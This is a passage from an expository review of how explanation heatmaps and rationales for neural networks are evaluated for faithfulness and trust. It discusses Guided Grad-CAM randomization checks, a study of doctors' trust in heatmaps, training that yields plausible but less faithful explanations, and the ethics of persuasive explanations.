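Guided Grad-CAM is harder to place in the table of four combinations. Online workers in the study by Selvaraju and colleagues gave it the better reliability ratings, and its heatmaps matched the study's occlusion maps most closely. But when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, the Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps hardly changed. It seems odd that heatmaps so insensitive to what a network has learned could help people pick the better of two networks.

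Both results can hold because the two studies varied different things. Adebayo and colleagues kept the network's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers, and changed only the weights. The raters compared VGG-16 and AlexNet, which differ in architecture as well as weights. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and starts with detectors 11 pixels wide, which it moves across the image four pixels at a time. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, all with detectors 3 pixels wide. Guided Backpropagation, which supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, works back through these layers, so it may draw finer pictures for VGG-16 whatever the weights are. Raters who preferred finer pictures would then have chosen VGG-16, the more accurate network, without finding out anything about what either network had learned.

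Neither team tested this inference, though Adebayo and colleagues point out that an explanation that ignores the weights may still depend on the architecture. A simple experiment could settle the question by showing raters Guided Grad-CAM pictures from a VGG-16 and an AlexNet, both with random weights. If raters still found VGG-16 more reliable by about the same margin, the original ratings would not be evidence that people had noticed what the networks had learned. It would be better for future trust studies to compare two networks with the same architecture, one trained well and one trained badly.

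Other differences between the studies may also matter. Adebayo and colleagues ran their large-scale test on Inception v3, a third architecture. Yona and Greenfeld found tasks on which Guided Backpropagation's output does depend on the weights.

The outlines that survive randomization usually mark the object anyway, which helps explain how Guided Grad-CAM can agree with occlusion maps and still fail the randomization test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* compares several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, on randomization tests and on tests that gradually damage the input, and reports that the two kinds of test give different results. A Guided Grad-CAM picture can therefore be a rough guide to where the evidence is, but its high ratings don't make it suitable for debugging a network.

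### What doctors look for in a heatmap

Showing a faithfulness score next to each explanation may not be enough for users to discount the bad ones. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested how 22 computer science students and 22 doctors respond to such scores. The participants judged models for three tasks: telling male from female monarch butterflies, telling monarchs from a similar species, and telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught only the students how to tell male butterflies from female ones, so the students were expert in that task and the doctors in the X-ray task.

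The models were fictional, and the researchers drew the heatmaps in Adobe Illustrator, marking either the region an expert would look at or an irrelevant one. Each heatmap came with an invented faithfulness score that was either extremely low (such as 0.05) or extremely high (such as 0.95). The score supposedly measured how often the explanation and the model gave the same or a similar output on slightly altered versions of the image, which is a local form of output agreement. The researchers told participants that each image involved a different model and that all the models were 97 percent accurate. Participants then chose one of five answers, from "reject the model" (-2) to "recommend the model" (2).

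The table shows how much the average answer changed. An asterisk marks the results that Han and colleagues count as statistically significant.

| Change | Doctors, X-rays (experts) | Students, X-rays (laypeople) | Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap marks the right region, high score | +1.81* | +0.23 | -0.10 |
| Heatmap marks the right region, low score | +1.11* | 0 | +0.25 |
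| High score instead of low, right region | +0.82 | +0.32 | +0.45 |
| High score instead of low, wrong region | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.80* |

When the faithfulness score was near zero, a heatmap that matched medical knowledge still raised the doctors' trust by 1.11 points, about 60 percent of its effect when the score was high. A score that low means the heatmap is almost worthless as a description of the model, so the region it marked would make no difference to a doctor who took the score seriously. One doctor wrote that seeing the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats" (the F value is the faithfulness score).

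The score itself had no significant effect on the doctors' trust, but it came close. When the heatmap marked the right region, a high score raised trust by 0.82 points, with a p-value of 0.0026. Han and colleagues made 36 comparisons, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014. They report this threshold as 0.0001, which must be a slip, because they mark several results with p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0014 as significant.

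Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether a heatmap matches what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about laypeople is thin. Only one of four comparisons was significant, and it came from doctors judging butterflies. The students who looked at X-rays hardly reacted to the faithfulness score printed next to each heatmap. Even the significant result only shows a reaction to that score. Participants could not have noticed whether the heatmaps themselves were faithful, because there was no network for the heatmaps to reflect.

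The evidence about doctors is better, but the appendix may contain a copying error and needs checking. It lists the same two test statistics, 5.78 and 4.5, for the doctors' X-ray results and for one group's results on the two butterfly species, even though the average differences differ. The effects are large for a scale that spans four points, and the doctors' written comments are consistent with them, so the direction of the effects is probably right even if the p-values are wrong.

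A hospital therefore shouldn't count on a printed score to protect doctors from an unfaithful heatmap that marks the right anatomy. It is safer not to show a heatmap that fails the faithfulness test.

### Training a network to give better-looking explanations

Developers can also train a network so that its heatmaps match what people expect. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tests whether this changes what the network relies on. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to name the item. They also planted a shortcut, either a colored square in the corner, a certain kind of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the right answer in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images. They then tested the networks on images with a random shortcut to measure how much the networks had depended on it.

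Two of the training methods penalize the network when its heatmap marks anything other than the clothing. Another, called sufficiency training, gives the network extra training images in which only the clothing remains, and doesn't use heatmaps.

On average, the penalties increased the share of the heatmap that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but they raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency training raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but had a smaller effect on the heatmaps. It worked best for squares and backgrounds, which are easy to cut away, and less well for tints, which also cover the clothing.

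Faithfulness followed neither pattern. The researchers measured it by removing pixels in two orders, from most to least important and from least to most important according to the explanation. After each step, they checked whether the network still gave its original label. The score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(U_k - T_k), \qquad w_k = \left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)^3$$

Here n is the number of steps. T is 1 if the label is unchanged after k steps of removing the most important pixels first, and 0 otherwise. U is defined the same way, but with the least important pixels removed first. A faithful explanation should give a high score, because the label should change quickly in the first order and slowly in the second. The weight w shrinks with each step, so the early steps count most.

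When backgrounds matched the answer 95 percent of the time, sufficiency training improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. When colored squares matched the answer 95 percent of the time, combining all the training methods improved accuracy, increased reliance on the clothing and improved the position of the heatmaps, but the faithfulness score fell again. The researchers think that training moved the heatmaps towards the clothing more than it moved the network's behavior. Before this training, a heatmap that marked the colored square could be highly faithful, because the network relied on the square. Such a heatmap would also have given users a good reason to distrust the network.

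Part of the drop may come from how the test measures faithfulness. Sufficiency training uses images in which an average color replaces the background, and the faithfulness test fills removed pixels with the same color. A network that has seen many such images may keep its label as more pixels are removed, which would lower its score even if its heatmaps are no worse. However, adding noise to the pixels instead of replacing them gave similar results, so the fill color is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

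The images were artificial and nobody rated the heatmaps, so the 14-point gain measures overlap with the clothing, not trust. But if other experts react as the doctors did, they will place a lot of trust in a network whose heatmaps mark the right object, even if it still depends on the shortcut.

### Should an explanation aim for trust?

Selvaraju and colleagues treat trust as a legitimate goal once a system is good enough. When a system is clearly worse than people, they want explanations to reveal its failures. When it is about as good as people, explanations should establish "appropriate trust and confidence". When it is much better, as in chess, people should learn from its explanations how to make better decisions.

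Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility on ethical grounds. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. When a model is wrong, they argue, making its explanation convincing turns an innocent mistake into something more like a lie.

In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A classifier labels the review negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. The developers trained the selector on words that people highlighted as reasons, and people avoid highlighting "Iran", so the selector learns to select "disappointed" instead. The bail explanation also omits the real reason, race, but its designers left it out deliberately.

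Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order of steps. The model first labels the full text, then a selector picks words, and a final check confirms that those words alone lead to the same label. This guarantees that the words support the label, and Jacovi and Goldberg claim nothing more. The word "disappointed" could still pass the check even if "Iran" had decided the label for the full review.

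Herman takes a position between these two, asking "When is it unethical to manipulate an explanation to better persuade users?" Herman's two-step method, which produces a faithful explanation first and then simplifies it, is a partial answer. Researchers can test the first step automatically, without user studies. The second step starts from a fixed explanation, so they can measure how much faithfulness is lost in simplifying it. For example, if the 40-level decision tree agrees with the network on 97 percent of inputs and the version cut to 10 levels agrees on 92 percent, the simplification lowers output agreement by 5 percentage points.

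The bail study shows why output agreement is not enough to control the second step. The explanation with all four facts agreed with the classifier on 98.9 percent of cases, and the one without race and gender agreed on 98.2 percent. If a designer left out race and gender to simplify the explanation, agreement would fall by only 0.7 points, and nobody would guess from this that the most important fact was missing. Herman's method therefore also needs a rule about content. The rule suggested earlier for written reasoning would work here too. A simplification must keep any factor if changing it changes the output and knowing about it would change how the reader judges the decision. Race in the bail classifier, postal code in the loan network and "Iran" in the film review all meet both conditions.

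With this rule, the three positions are mostly compatible. A designer can adapt an explanation's format, vocabulary and amount of harmless detail to its readers without manipulating them. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want explanations to convey information in the way users expect, which requires some knowledge of the users. It becomes manipulation when a designer chooses what an explanation claims about the network because the claim raises trust.

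Appropriate trust is a better target than trust, since an explanation that persuades people to accept every answer would fail to meet it. But it can't replace faithfulness, because people can learn to judge answers better from material that doesn't describe the network, such as arguments for and against an answer. Offering this kind of help is fine as long as users know that it is advice about the answer and doesn't describe how the network reached it.

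### What an evaluation should report

- The claim about the network that users will rely on, and whether the evaluation tests faithfulness, trust or both. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* also asks for a clear statement of the goal.
- The faithfulness test and its raw scores, with the scores of a random explanation for comparison.
- Output agreement, including on cases where someone has separated features that normally occur together.
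- Any important factor that the explanation leaves out, and how much each simplification cost.
- How often people accepted right answers and wrong answers, with and without the explanation.
- Who the participants were, how many saw each version, and how many comparisons the researchers made.
- How good the network is, and any known faults that ought to lower trust in it.
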